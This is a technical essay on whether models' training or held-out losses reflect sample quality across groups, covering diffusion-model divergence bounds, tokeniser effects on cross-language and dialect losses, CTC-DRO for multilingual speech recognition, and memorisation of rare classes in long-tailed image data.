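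Pinsker's inequality gives no information when the KL divergence is above 2 nats, because its upper bound on TV is then greater than 1. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (Pai, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside a second bound, √(1 − *e*^(−KL)), which always stays below 1. But at 4.61 nats the second bound is 0.995, so it hardly restricts the samples either.

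Trained image models have excess losses far above these thresholds. In *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with losses from 2.90 to 3.16 bits per value. The difference is about 550 nats per image, so the model with the highest loss has an excess at least 25,000 times larger than 0.02 nats. It still made good pictures, and its FID of 3.98 was better than the 5.40 of the model with the lowest loss. Pinsker's inequality therefore doesn't explain why trained models produce good samples.

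### Why FID can be high when the KL divergence is low

A small KL divergence limits how often a model makes bad images, but not how bad they are. A few extreme images can greatly change the feature means and covariances that FID compares.

In a simple example, a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real images. A model reproduces this distribution 99% of the time and otherwise produces an image with a feature value of 100. The KL divergence is only 0.01 nats, but the generated mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 10, so FID is 1² + 9² = 82. If the bad images have a feature value of 1,000, FID is about 9,800 and the KL divergence is still 0.01.

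Pixel values are bounded, so the features a fixed network computes from them are bounded too, and so is FID. If no two images are more than a distance *R* apart in feature space, FID is at most *R*² × TV, where TV is the total variation distance. A KL divergence of 0.02 limits TV to 0.1 by Pinsker's inequality, so with *R* = 20 this only guarantees an FID of at most 40, which would be very poor for a modern generator.

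Theorists face the same problem with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the samples would have to move to become real data. (FID is the squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with the measured means and covariances.) *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for this distance, but only if the data lie within a bounded region and the program moves stray samples back towards it.

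### Denoising errors and likelihood weights

For diffusion models, a guarantee has to start from denoising errors. Song and colleagues provide one based on the score, which is the direction of change in an image that raises the density of noisy images fastest. For a noisy image *x*, the score equals (*m*(*x*) − *x*)/σ², where *m* is the ideal denoiser, so any error in denoising is also an error in the score.

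In the notation used for the ideal denoiser, their theorem becomes

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\ \le\ \int\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert D(x)-m(x)\rVert^2\,d\ln\sigma\ +\ \text{starting error}$$

The squared distance is the excess denoising loss at noise level σ. The starting error is usually tiny, and arises because the sampler begins with pure noise, while even a very noisy photograph contains a trace of the original.

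The proof compares two random paths from noise to image, one following the true score and the other following the network's. Girsanov's theorem turns the divergence between the paths into a sum of squared differences between the two scores. The finished images are the ends of the paths, so their divergence can't exceed that of the whole paths.

If the network receives the group label, the theorem applies to each group separately. If it doesn't, the theorem only covers the whole dataset, and the guarantee for a group gets weaker as its share of the data *p*(*a*) gets smaller:

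$$D_{KL}(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)\ \le\ \frac{D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{p(a)}$$

For a group that makes up 1% of the data, the limit is a hundred times higher than for the dataset as a whole.

The factor 1/σ² is the likelihood weighting, and most training methods use something else. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, worked out how common methods compare. They express every loss as an error in predicting the added noise, in which case the likelihood weighting is the same at all noise levels. Their formulas give the following weights, scaled to 1 where noise and signal are equally strong:

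| Noise relative to signal | Likelihood | EDM | Noise prediction, cosine schedule | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 10 |

All three ordinary methods give little weight to errors at low noise levels, which mostly affect fine detail. Suppose two groups have the same excess loss under the EDM weights, but one group's errors are all at a noise level of 0.01 and the other's are all at 1. The upper bound on the KL divergence is then about 170 times higher for the first group. Equal excess losses guarantee equal bounds only if the training weights are the likelihood weights or the groups' errors have the same pattern across noise levels.

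Kingma and Gao also prove that a loss whose weight never falls as the noise increases is equivalent to a likelihood loss on images with varying amounts of added noise. Flow matching meets this condition, but EDM and noise prediction with the cosine schedule don't. A very small excess loss in flow matching therefore ensures that real and generated images are hard to tell apart once noise is added to both, but it constrains their fine detail less.

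Engineers could train with the likelihood weights, but this usually worsens FID. Song and colleagues tried it with their basic model, along with a method that makes the loss less erratic. On CIFAR-10, the likelihood loss fell from 3.16 to 2.95 bits per value, while FID rose from 3.98 to 6.03. On small ImageNet images, the loss fell from 3.90 to 3.86 and FID rose from 8.34 to 11.15. They report no obvious visual difference, so the change in FID may overstate the decline in image quality.

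The theorem also covers only samplers that add fresh random noise as they go. Many fast samplers are deterministic, including the one Song and colleagues used for these FID scores. They found that the likelihood weights also improved the deterministic sampler's likelihood, but they had no proof that the weights always would.

### Errors from the sampler

Song and colleagues assume that the sampler takes infinitely many steps. Chen and colleagues allow for a finite number, which gives three sources of error:

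$$\mathrm{TV}\ \lesssim\ \underbrace{e^{-T}\sqrt{D_{KL}(P\,\|\,\mathcal{N})}}_{\text{start}}+\underbrace{(L\sqrt{dh}+Lmh)\sqrt{T}}_{\text{steps}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon\sqrt{T}}_{\text{score}}$$

Here *T* is the length of the noising process, 𝒩 is pure noise, *h* is the step size, *d* is the number of values in an image, *m* is the typical size of an image vector and ε is the largest typical score error at any step. *L* measures how abruptly the score can change between similar images. The symbol ≲ omits an unknown constant, so the theorem shows how the error grows but can't be used to certify a particular model.

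The middle term can differ between groups even when their score errors are equal. If the data are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the varied group above and 0.5 for the uniform group, *L* is 1 for the varied group and 4 for the uniform group. The uniform group would then need steps 16 times smaller to keep the main part of this term equal. These are upper limits, and the actual errors may be much closer together.

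*Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization* (Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues, 2023) removes the condition on *L* by stopping the sampler just before the noise reaches zero. Its theorem sums the squared score errors, each multiplied by the length of its step. For the noising process used in the paper, this is a step-by-step version of the likelihood weighting. The required number of steps grows roughly in proportion to *d*/KL. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a divergence of 0.02 would take about 150,000 steps for a 32 by 32 colour picture.

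Real samplers often use about 50 steps, so this requirement is probably far too strict for ordinary images. But some difficult distributions need many steps. *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, just getting TV below 0.99 takes roughly √*d* uses of the network, even with accurate scores. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the standard proof works for all random samplers, but deterministic ones need other arguments.

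In *Error accumulation in reverse diffusion with an imperfect score*, Giapitzakis, Moitra and colleagues (2026) find that when data form well-separated clusters, the score error has a limited effect on properties that are equally common in every cluster, however long the noising process, but may accumulate for properties that differ between clusters. Suppose photographs of men and women form two clusters, and the same share of each was taken outdoors. The model should then get the share of outdoor pictures about right, but it could still get the proportion of women wrong.

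Giapitzakis and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that diffusion models can produce realistic images while getting the proportions of different classes wrong. Their theorem gives an upper limit, so it shows that such mistakes are possible but not that they will happen. The same theory could apply within a group, for example if photographs of women form separate clusters by age or hairstyle. The model could then generate every kind of picture well but some kinds too rarely.

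### Loss and quality across models

Engineers can reasonably object that real models don't behave like the noise generator. Within a family of similar models, a lower loss usually means better samples.

In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Esser, Kulal and colleagues trained text-to-image models of different sizes, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The loss on new images fell smoothly as model size and training time increased, and it correlated strongly with human preferences and with two automatic tests of whether pictures match their prompts. On one of these tests, GenEval, models of four sizes scored 0.58, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.68, from smallest to largest.

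Earlier work found similar trends. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), FID and likelihood both improved with more computation, and in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), larger models had lower training losses and better FID, precision and recall.

In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirmed the pattern for models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters. Loss, FID and other quality scores all improved predictably with more compute, but the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data depended on the score. As budgets grew, the best FID required increasing data much faster than model size, whereas the best CLIPScore, which measures how well images match their prompts, required increasing model size faster than data. So even within one model family, the model with the lowest loss for its budget may not have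 the best samples by every measure.

The correlation can also fail when the training weights change. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training methods and warned that the methods' losses are not comparable and do not necessarily track sample quality. Two versions of their method differed only in how often they trained on each noise level. On ImageNet, one had an FID of 45.78 and the other 80.41, although the second matched its prompts slightly better.

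These studies compare whole models, and the pattern may not carry over to groups within a model for several reasons. Models tested on the same data have the same lowest attainable loss, so any difference in their losses is a difference in excess loss, the amount above that minimum. Xu and colleagues relied on this when they subtracted a single minimum, 0.015, from the losses of a family of models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The remaining losses closely followed a power law. Photographs of men and photographs of women would each need their own minimum.

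A larger network or longer training tends to reduce many kinds of error together, so the loss can serve as a summary of them. But two groups in the same network can differ because one has more varied photographs, fewer examples or errors at different noise levels, and these differences don't have to affect the loss and the samples in the same way.

Invented figures for three models show how the correlation can hold across models for each group but reverse between groups:

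| Model | Loss, men / women | FID, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 / 0.24 | 12 / 16 |
| Medium | 0.25 / 0.20 | 8 / 11 |
| Large | 0.22 / 0.18 | 6 / 8 |

For men and women separately, a lower loss goes with a better FID. But in every model, women have a lower loss than men and a worse FID. Min-max training would therefore concentrate on men, even though the pictures of women are worse.

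The scaling results support comparing a group with itself across model versions more than they support comparing two groups. If a new version of a model has a lower loss on women's photographs than the old one, with the same training weights and sampler, its pictures of women are probably better. To test whether the loss can also be used to compare men with women, researchers could plot each group's loss against its sample quality for every model in a family. If both groups' points fell on the same curve, equal losses would be good evidence of equal quality in that family.

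## Languages and dialects whose losses are not in the same unit

Two groups' losses can be compared only if they are in the same unit. Photographs of men and of women at one resolution have the same number of pixels, so their losses per image are in the same unit. Engineers usually measure a language model's loss per token, but a token can be a whole word in one language and a single letter in another. A model can therefore have equal losses in two languages even though it predicts one of them far better.

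### Loss per token and loss per sentence

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens. Engineers usually build its vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together in a sample of text. Common English words become single tokens, while words from languages and dialects that are rare in the sample break into pieces. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gives the example of "building", which might be one token, and "buildin'", which might be three.

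A sentence's total loss is its loss per token multiplied by its number of tokens. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats per token in both English and a second language, and a sentence takes 10 tokens in English but 25 in translation. The sentence's total loss is then 20 nats in English and 50 in the second language. If the model instead predicted both versions equally well, at 20 nats each, the losses per token would be 2.0 and 0.8, and min-max training on loss per token would concentrate on English.

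The same problem arises when two models use different tokenisers for one language. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) compares models for single languages of southern India with one model for four of them. On Telugu, the joint model has lower perplexity than the Telugu model, 39.70 against 42.34, but it is worse per byte of text, with a loss of 0.409 bits against 0.373. These figures imply that the joint model's tokeniser cuts the same text into about 12% more tokens, which are easier to predict on average.

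### GPT-2 on Russian

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) shows how misleading loss per token can be. The study tested GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English, on professional translations of the same sentences into four languages. It also gave the model a grammar test of sentence pairs, one correct and one with an error such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. The model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score about 0.5.

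| Language | Loss per token | Loss per sentence | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.91 | 99.34 | 0.97 |
| Chinese | 3.49 | 277.67 | 0.54 |
| Russian | 2.25 | 248.56 | 0.43 |
| Arabic | 2.50 | 251.00 | 0.50 |

GPT-2's loss per token is lowest on Russian and highest on English. Min-max training on these losses would start with English, the only language the model is proficient in. Dividing the loss per sentence by the loss per token gives about 25 tokens for a typical English sentence and 110 for a Russian one. The tokeniser has few Russian words in its vocabulary, so it splits Russian text into very short pieces, each of which is easy to predict.

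Loss per sentence ranks English first by a wide margin, in line with the grammar test. It is less useful for ranking the other three languages, because GPT-2's grammar scores are near or below chance in all of them. The grammar items also differ between languages in number and difficulty, and the Chinese items come from a separate test.

The grammar test scores sentences that people supplied, so it doesn't measure what GPT-2 would write. A model could recognise correct Russian verbs and still produce poor or repetitive Russian.

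### Bytes, characters and paraphrases

Dividing the loss by bytes or characters removes the influence of the tokeniser, but the result then depends on the writing system. Computers store most Latin letters in one byte and Khmer characters in three, which lowers the loss per byte of Khmer text. Chinese needs few characters per sentence, which raises its loss per character.

*Apples to Apples?* measured these effects with 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of one another. Loss per token had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the number of tokens, and loss per byte had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the number of bytes, so texts with more tokens or bytes tended to appear easier. Loss per sentence had no significant correlation with the number of tokens, bytes or characters. However, its correlation with the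 number of characters was −0.38, and a test on ten languages would easily miss a real effect of that size.

The ranking of languages by loss also depends on the unit in large multilingual models. BLOOM's training data included no Russian, but Russian had the best loss per token of the four languages that *Apples to Apples?* tested. Chinese made up 18% of the data but had the worst loss per byte. Only loss per sentence ranked the languages by their share of the training data.

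Even loss per sentence relies on assumptions, which Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) set out in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*. One is that all human languages share an underlying statistical pattern that a model can learn from any of them. Without it, losses in two languages measure fit to two different distributions. Another is that translations with the same meaning are equally informative. But loss depends on how predictable the wording is, and people can express the same meaning in common or unusual words.

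*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) illustrates this with invented perplexities. A Spanish model has a perplexity of 20 on "Sabe jugar al ajedrez". An English model has a perplexity of 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both English sentences are valid translations, so which model looks better depends on the translation chosen.

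Poelman and de Lhoneux tested the problem on about 2,000 English news sentences. Each had four German versions written by people, two translations and two free paraphrases of those translations. For 47% of the sentences, the English loss per token fell between the lowest and highest German losses, so the choice of German version determined which language looked harder.

Averaging helped at first, since the four German sets had average losses between 6.43 and 6.64, all below the English average of 6.91. Poelman and de Lhoneux then put the easiest German version of every sentence into one set and the hardest into another. The averages became 5.89 and 7.23, one below the English average and one above it. This selection was deliberately extreme, and an ordinary test set would not contain only the easiest or hardest wordings. The result casts more doubt on small gaps between languages than on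 one as large as GPT-2's.

*Apples to Apples?* responds that free paraphrases can add or remove information, and repeats the test with only the two translations. English had a lower loss per sentence than German every time, even with the easiest translation of each sentence, and the ranking became stable at about 500 sentences. The paper acknowledges that including the paraphrases could change this, and that loss per sentence depends on both how well a model has learned a language and how much information the language carries, so two languages may still differ in their lowest attainable loss.

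### Dialects of English

Dialects of one language share a script, which removes the problem with bytes, but tokenisers still treat them differently. Yang compared tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with versions people rewrote in Standard American English. Across several common tokenisers, the AAVE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average. Yang also used a program to rewrite standard English text in five dialects. Appalachian, African American and Chicano English typically took more tokens than the standard text, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer.

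Loss per token can make a dialect look harder to model than it is if the dialect's text splits into fewer tokens. If an Indian English text and its standard version both have a total loss of 100 nats, but the Indian English text has 45 tokens and the standard version has 50, their losses per token are 2.22 and 2.00.

For AAVE, the effect probably goes the other way. Yang measured the losses of nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on reasoning problems written in both dialects. Every model had a higher loss per token on the AAVE versions. The average difference was 0.56 nats, so the models gave a typical token about 43% less probability in AAVE. If these problems also take more tokens in AAVE, as the tweets do, the gap for a whole problem is even wider.

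To test whether the tokeniser was responsible, Yang gave instruction-tuned versions of the models the problems one character at a time. The models' next-character predictions were still less certain in AAVE for 93% of the pairs. The difference in accuracy between the dialects grew in five models and shrank in four. Tokenising the input therefore doesn't explain the gap, but tokenisation could still have contributed during training, when the models learned from text split in the usual way.

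AAVE prompts lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while random typing errors and translations into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Yet AAVE and typing errors raised the models' uncertainty about the next token by similar amounts, on average 0.29 and 0.22 nats. Uncertainty about a prompt was therefore a poor guide to how well the models would answer it. Accuracy on these prompts measures how well the models understand a dialect but is little evidence of how well they write it.

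No published study seems to compare a model's loss in each language with the quality and variety of the text it writes in that language. Poelman and de Lhoneux explicitly leave quality aside and note that lower perplexity sometimes goes with less natural text. A researcher could have one model write articles in many languages and calculate precision and recall against real articles in each, but this would require an embedding model that works equally well in all of them.

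### Speech recognition and the length of recordings

The closest evidence comes from speech recognition, where researchers check the text a model produces. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained models to transcribe several languages and found that min-max training often worsened performance on the worst-performing language.

Their models use a loss called connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. The program divides a recording into short frames, and at each frame the network gives a probability to every character and to a blank. To turn a sequence of frames into text, the program merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks, so "a, a, blank" and "blank, a, blank" both become "a". The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all sequences that give the right transcript:

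$$L_{\text{CTC}}=-\log\sum_{Z\to Y}\ \prod_{d=1}^{D}p(z_d\mid X)$$

Here *X* is the recording, *Y* the transcript, *D* the number of frames and *Z* a sequence that reduces to *Y*.

This loss usually rises with the length of the recording. Suppose the transcript is "a", and at every frame the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4. With two frames, three sequences give the right transcript, with a total probability of 0.84 and a loss of 0.17. The loss is 0.23 with three frames and 0.46 with four, although the network is no less accurate at any frame.

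Average recording length differed greatly between languages in the training data. It was 2.6 seconds for Min Nan, a Chinese language, and 12.6 seconds for Romanian. Spanish had many long recordings and therefore a high loss, so min-max training gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages with the fewest errors. Languages also differ in sound and recording quality, which can affect the lowest loss a model can reach on each one.

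The version of min-max training in this study, group DRO, gives every language *g* a weight *q* and trains on all of them in proportion. After each batch, it multiplies the weight by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

The constant η sets how fast the weights change. If two languages start with equal weights and their losses stay at 3 and 2, then with η = 0.1 the first has over 99% of the weight after 50 updates. Similarly, in practice, almost all the weight was on one language for long stretches of training.

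### Two corrections

Bartelds and colleagues would ideally have used the excess loss, adjusted for length. They considered subtracting a baseline, as Oren and colleagues did for text, but knew of no simple, reliable model of how hard speech is to recognise. Their method, CTC-DRO, instead changes group DRO in two ways.

The first concerns length. Every batch contains about 50 seconds of recordings in one language, which could be twenty short recordings or four long ones. The program adds up the recordings' losses instead of averaging them, and updates the weights only after it has processed every language.

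The other change stops one language from taking all the weight. The program divides each loss by the language's current weight plus a constant α:

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g/(q_g+\alpha)}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h/(q_h+\alpha)}}$$

The larger a language's weight, the smaller its next increase. The weights stop changing when *L*/(*q* + α) is the same for every language. For two languages with losses of 3 and 2, the weights settle at 0.62 and 0.38 if α is 0.1, and at 0.80 and 0.20 if α is 1. CTC-DRO still gives more weight to languages with a high loss, but it no longer aims to minimise the highest loss regardless of the effect on the other languages.

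Dividing each recording's loss by its length would have been simpler, but it made group DRO perform worse. In one test, the error rate for the worst language rose from 86.6% to 91.5% with division by the number of frames, and to 170.7% with division by the length of the transcript. Bartelds and colleagues explain that dividing the loss also reduces the influence on the network of long recordings, which contain the most information. They did not report a test that used the divided loss only to choose the group weights.

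### Error rates for the worst language and on average

The character error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters, divided by the number of characters in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if a model adds many characters. Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, on five sets of six languages with an hour of recordings per language. They repeated two of the sets with more data, which makes 14 comparisons. Each cell shows the error rate for the worst language first and the average over languages second, in percent:

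| Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 comparisons | 63.8 / 22.2 | 67.8 / 29.2 | 47.8 / 19.2 |
| Worst language Cantonese, XLS-R, more data | 97.2 / 28.0 | 102.9 / 44.0 | 51.4 / 18.8 |
| Worst language Japanese, XLS-R | 114.8 / 29.9 | 92.9 / 36.8 | 71.5 / 23.8 |
| Worst language Min Nan, MMS | 60.8 / 23.4 | 86.6 / 30.5 | 56.8 / 22.9 |
| Worst language Khmer, XLS-R | 33.2 / 17.0 | 38.0 / 25.1 | 32.2 / 17.7 |

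Group DRO raised the average error rate in all 14 comparisons and the worst language's error rate in seven. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 and the average in 13. The largest improvement was in the set with Cantonese, where the worst error rate fell by 47% and the average by 33%.

The small improvements may be due to chance. Bartelds and colleagues repeated the experiments on the two language sets with the smallest gains, using four random seeds. For XLS-R, the worst error rate in the set with Min Nan fell from 76.4% to 58.6% on average, but in the set with Khmer it rose from 33.2% to 34.7%.

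Removing either correction from CTC-DRO raised the error rate. In the set with Japanese, XLS-R's error rate on its worst language was 71.5% with the full method, 115.2% without the length-matched batches and 194.2% without the change to the weights. The baseline also used length-matched batches, so CTC-DRO's advantage over ordinary training comes from how it weights the languages.

Transcribing speech is much more constrained than writing a biography. Each recording has one correct transcript, so there is no diversity to measure. The test is still informative about generative models because it scores the text the model produces, not the probability it assigns to a known transcript. A CTC model predicts every frame from the recording alone, so its earlier mistakes don't affect later predictions, and exposure bias can't explain why a language with a high loss had few errors.

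CTC-DRO also raised error rates for some languages. In the set with Japanese, MMS's error rate fell from 90.0% to 57.5% for Japanese but rose from 5.4% to 10.9% for German and from 30.2% to 39.2% for Hebrew. The changes were larger in a test of XLS-R on 18 languages with more data. The error rate fell from 95.5% to 44.1% for Burmese and from 28.2% to 25.4% on average, but rose from 9.4% to 21.1% for Guarani and from 7.5% to 26.4% for Swati.

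## Small groups whose training data are memorised

A model can have a low training loss on a small group because it has memorised the group's few training examples. Its loss on new examples from that group may be much higher. Engineers check for this by measuring the loss on held-out data, which are real examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the held-out loss minus the training loss. It tends to be larger for smaller groups, so two groups with equal training losses can have very different losses on new data.

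### Perfect training accuracy in the worst group

An early demonstration used classifiers, which label images instead of generating them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond men are the smallest of the four groups defined by hair colour and gender, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs, so a network can score well on average by associating blond hair with women.

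They compared ordinary training with min-max training under different amounts of regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, in percent, on training photographs and then on new ones:

| Regularisation | Ordinary training | Min-max training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
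| Early stopping | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |

With standard settings, both networks classified almost every training photograph correctly but misclassified most new photographs from the worst group. Min-max training had nothing to correct, because every group's training loss was already close to zero.

The strong penalty adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, multiplied by a constant that Sagawa and colleagues raised from 0.0001 to 0.1. The network could then no longer fit all the training photographs. Ordinary training left the worst group with low accuracy, while min-max training kept that group's accuracy high on both training and new photographs. Early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the data perfectly, had a similar effect. With min-max training, the strong penalty lowered average accuracy on new photographs only slightly, from 94.7% to 93.5%.

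Min-max training and ordinary training can perform differently on new examples even when both fit the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, both methods reached 100% worst-group accuracy on the training images with standard settings. On new images, worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with min-max training and 60.0% with ordinary training.

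### A correction for group size

The generalisation gap varied between groups even with the strong penalty. In the Waterbirds network trained with min-max, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the number of training examples in each group, *n*ₐ:

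$$\min_\theta\ \max_a\left\{L_a(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_a}}\right\}$$

The constant *C* has to be found by trial and error. With *C* = 2, the extra term is 0.27 for a group of 56 images, the size of the smallest Waterbirds group, and 0.027 for a group of 5,600. If the larger group has a training loss of 0.30, min-max training pushes the smaller group's loss down towards 0.06. This gap in training loss is meant to equalise the two groups' losses on new data.

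This raised the worst group's accuracy on new images from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With *C* = 4, the correction was too strong, improving results for small groups but worsening them for large ones.

The same correction could backfire in an image generator because it directs more training towards the smallest groups, and more training on a few dozen images may just make the generator copy them more closely. In these classifiers, the strong penalty kept the network from memorising.

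### Denoising with a handful of training images

Sagawa and colleagues note that earlier work on min-max training dealt with models, including generative ones, whose training loss cannot approach zero. A diffusion model's training loss can still fall below the lowest loss any model could reach on new images.

The effect is easy to calculate at very high noise, where the best output for a class is simply the average of its training images. If the images have variance *s*² and the class has *n* training images, the expected losses are

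$$L_{\text{training}}=s^2\left(1-\frac1n\right),\qquad L_{\text{held-out}}=s^2\left(1+\frac1n\right)$$

With 5,000 images, the training loss and the loss on new images are both about *s*². With five images, the training loss is 0.8*s*² and the loss on new images is 1.2*s*². An engineer who compared only training losses would think the model was 20% better on the class with five images, although it is 20% worse on new images of that class.

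At low noise the difference can be much larger. For example, a class of one-pixel images might have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 but only two training images, 0.25 and 0.75. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the denoiser with the lowest training loss outputs almost exactly whichever training value is closer to the noisy value, so its training loss is practically zero. On new images its loss is about 0.021, roughly eight times the 0.0025 it would get by returning the noisy value unchanged.

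A sampler that uses this denoiser always ends at 0.25 or 0.75, like the lookup table that returns stored images. Precision is 100%, because both values are realistic. Recall on new images is close to zero, because each generated image is identical to its nearest neighbours, so the sphere around it has a radius of zero. If an evaluator used the two training images as the real data, recall would be 100%, and FID would be zero as long as both values appeared equally often. Tests for memorisation therefore need real images that the model has not trained on.

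How close a real network comes to this extreme depends on its capacity, the length of training and the number of images. In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on balanced versions of CIFAR-10 with 5,000, 1,000, 500 or 100 images per class and examined the features in the network's narrowest layer. With 5,000 images per class, features from the same class tended to cluster together. With fewer images, the features scattered, which they attribute to the network memorising single images instead of learning what a class has in common.

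With 50 training images per class, the ten generated pictures shown for each class are nearly identical to training images, though some are mirrored. The paper does not report how often copying occurred, so the experiment doesn't establish the number of images per class at which it starts.

### Rare classes among common ones

Small groups usually appear alongside much larger ones. Researchers imitate this by deleting images from balanced datasets until a few classes have many images and most have few. They call the result a long-tailed dataset. The long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images of aeroplanes and 50 of trucks. In the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, the most common class has 500 images and the rarest has five.

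Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* that image quality fell steadily as classes became rarer. FID rose, the objects became hard to recognise, and pictures of the rarest classes had little variety. They added a penalty that makes the network's outputs for different classes more similar, especially at high noise, so that rare classes can benefit from common ones.

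In *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025) looked directly for copying by generating 1,000 pictures for each of several rare classes and picking out the ten closest to a given training image. For worms, which had five training images, an ordinary diffusion model repeated the same vertical worm. The ten closest pictures out of 1,000 will always look somewhat alike, so this doesn't establish that copying was common. The better evidence is a map of image features, on which most of the generated worms lay close to the five training images.

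Rodriguez and colleagues describe a different failure in long-tailed data. In the network's narrowest layer, the features of rare classes overlapped with those of common classes, and the generated pictures mixed the two. Trucks had 50 training images in the long-tailed dataset, the same number as in the balanced experiment that produced near-copies. The number of images in a class therefore can't be the only cause, and the size of the other classes seems to matter too.

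Both accounts could be right, since a class with five images may be easier to memorise than one with 50. The two studies also rely on different evidence, one mainly on generated pictures and the other mainly on features inside the network.

Copying should lower a rare class's training loss, while confusion with common classes may raise it. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Rodriguez and colleagues report losses by class, so the low training loss of memorised classes is an inference. It would be simple to test, because the images deleted to make a dataset long-tailed can serve as held-out data. A CIFAR-100 class cut to five training images, for example, has 495 others available.

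### FID by class frequency

Chen and colleagues do report FID for common and rare classes. They sorted the classes of two long-tailed datasets by number of training images and divided them into thirds. An ordinary diffusion model had the following FID:

| Classes | Share of training images | TinyImageNet | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common third | 80% | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| Middle third | 17% | 33.3 | 20.3 |
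| Rarest third | 3% | 40.1 | 23.7 |

Chen and colleagues also trained a TinyImageNet model on the full, balanced dataset. Its FID for the same rare classes was 25.6, which is 14.5 points lower than with long-tailed data. That difference therefore comes from the long-tailed training data, not from greater variety in the real images. In CIFAR-100, FID for the rare classes was 17.45 with long-tailed data and 8.97 with balanced data.

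They also tested resampling, which shows the network images from rare classes more often. On average this has the same effect on training as giving those classes a higher weight in the loss. On TinyImageNet, it lowered FID for the rarest third from 40.1 to 33.6. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, it gave these overall scores after 900,000 training steps:

| Training | Precision | Recall | FID |
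|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| With resampling | 73.6 | 16.6 | 16.7 |

Precision rose and recall fell, as one would expect if the network had started to copy its rare images. FID improved anyway, so anyone looking only at FID would have missed the loss of variety. But the scores cover all classes together, so they don't show whether the rare classes lost variety.

### Adding a second loss

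Both 2025 studies try to improve the images generated for rare classes by adding terms to the denoising loss. One of Chen and colleagues' terms pulls the network's prediction for each class towards its prediction without a class label, mainly at high noise, where pictures of different classes still look similar. Another term pushes the features of different images apart. Combined with resampling, the two terms lowered FID for the rare ImageNet classes from 33.9 to 22.5. Overall recall was 17.3, higher than with resampling alone but below the 18.6 of ordinary training.

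Rodriguez and colleagues take almost the opposite approach, pulling features of the same class together and pushing different classes apart, mainly at low noise. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, FID fell from 7.70 to 5.37 and recall rose from 0.50 to 0.59. Their method also improved FID on the balanced version, from 3.91 to 2.86, so some of the gain probably has little to do with rare classes.

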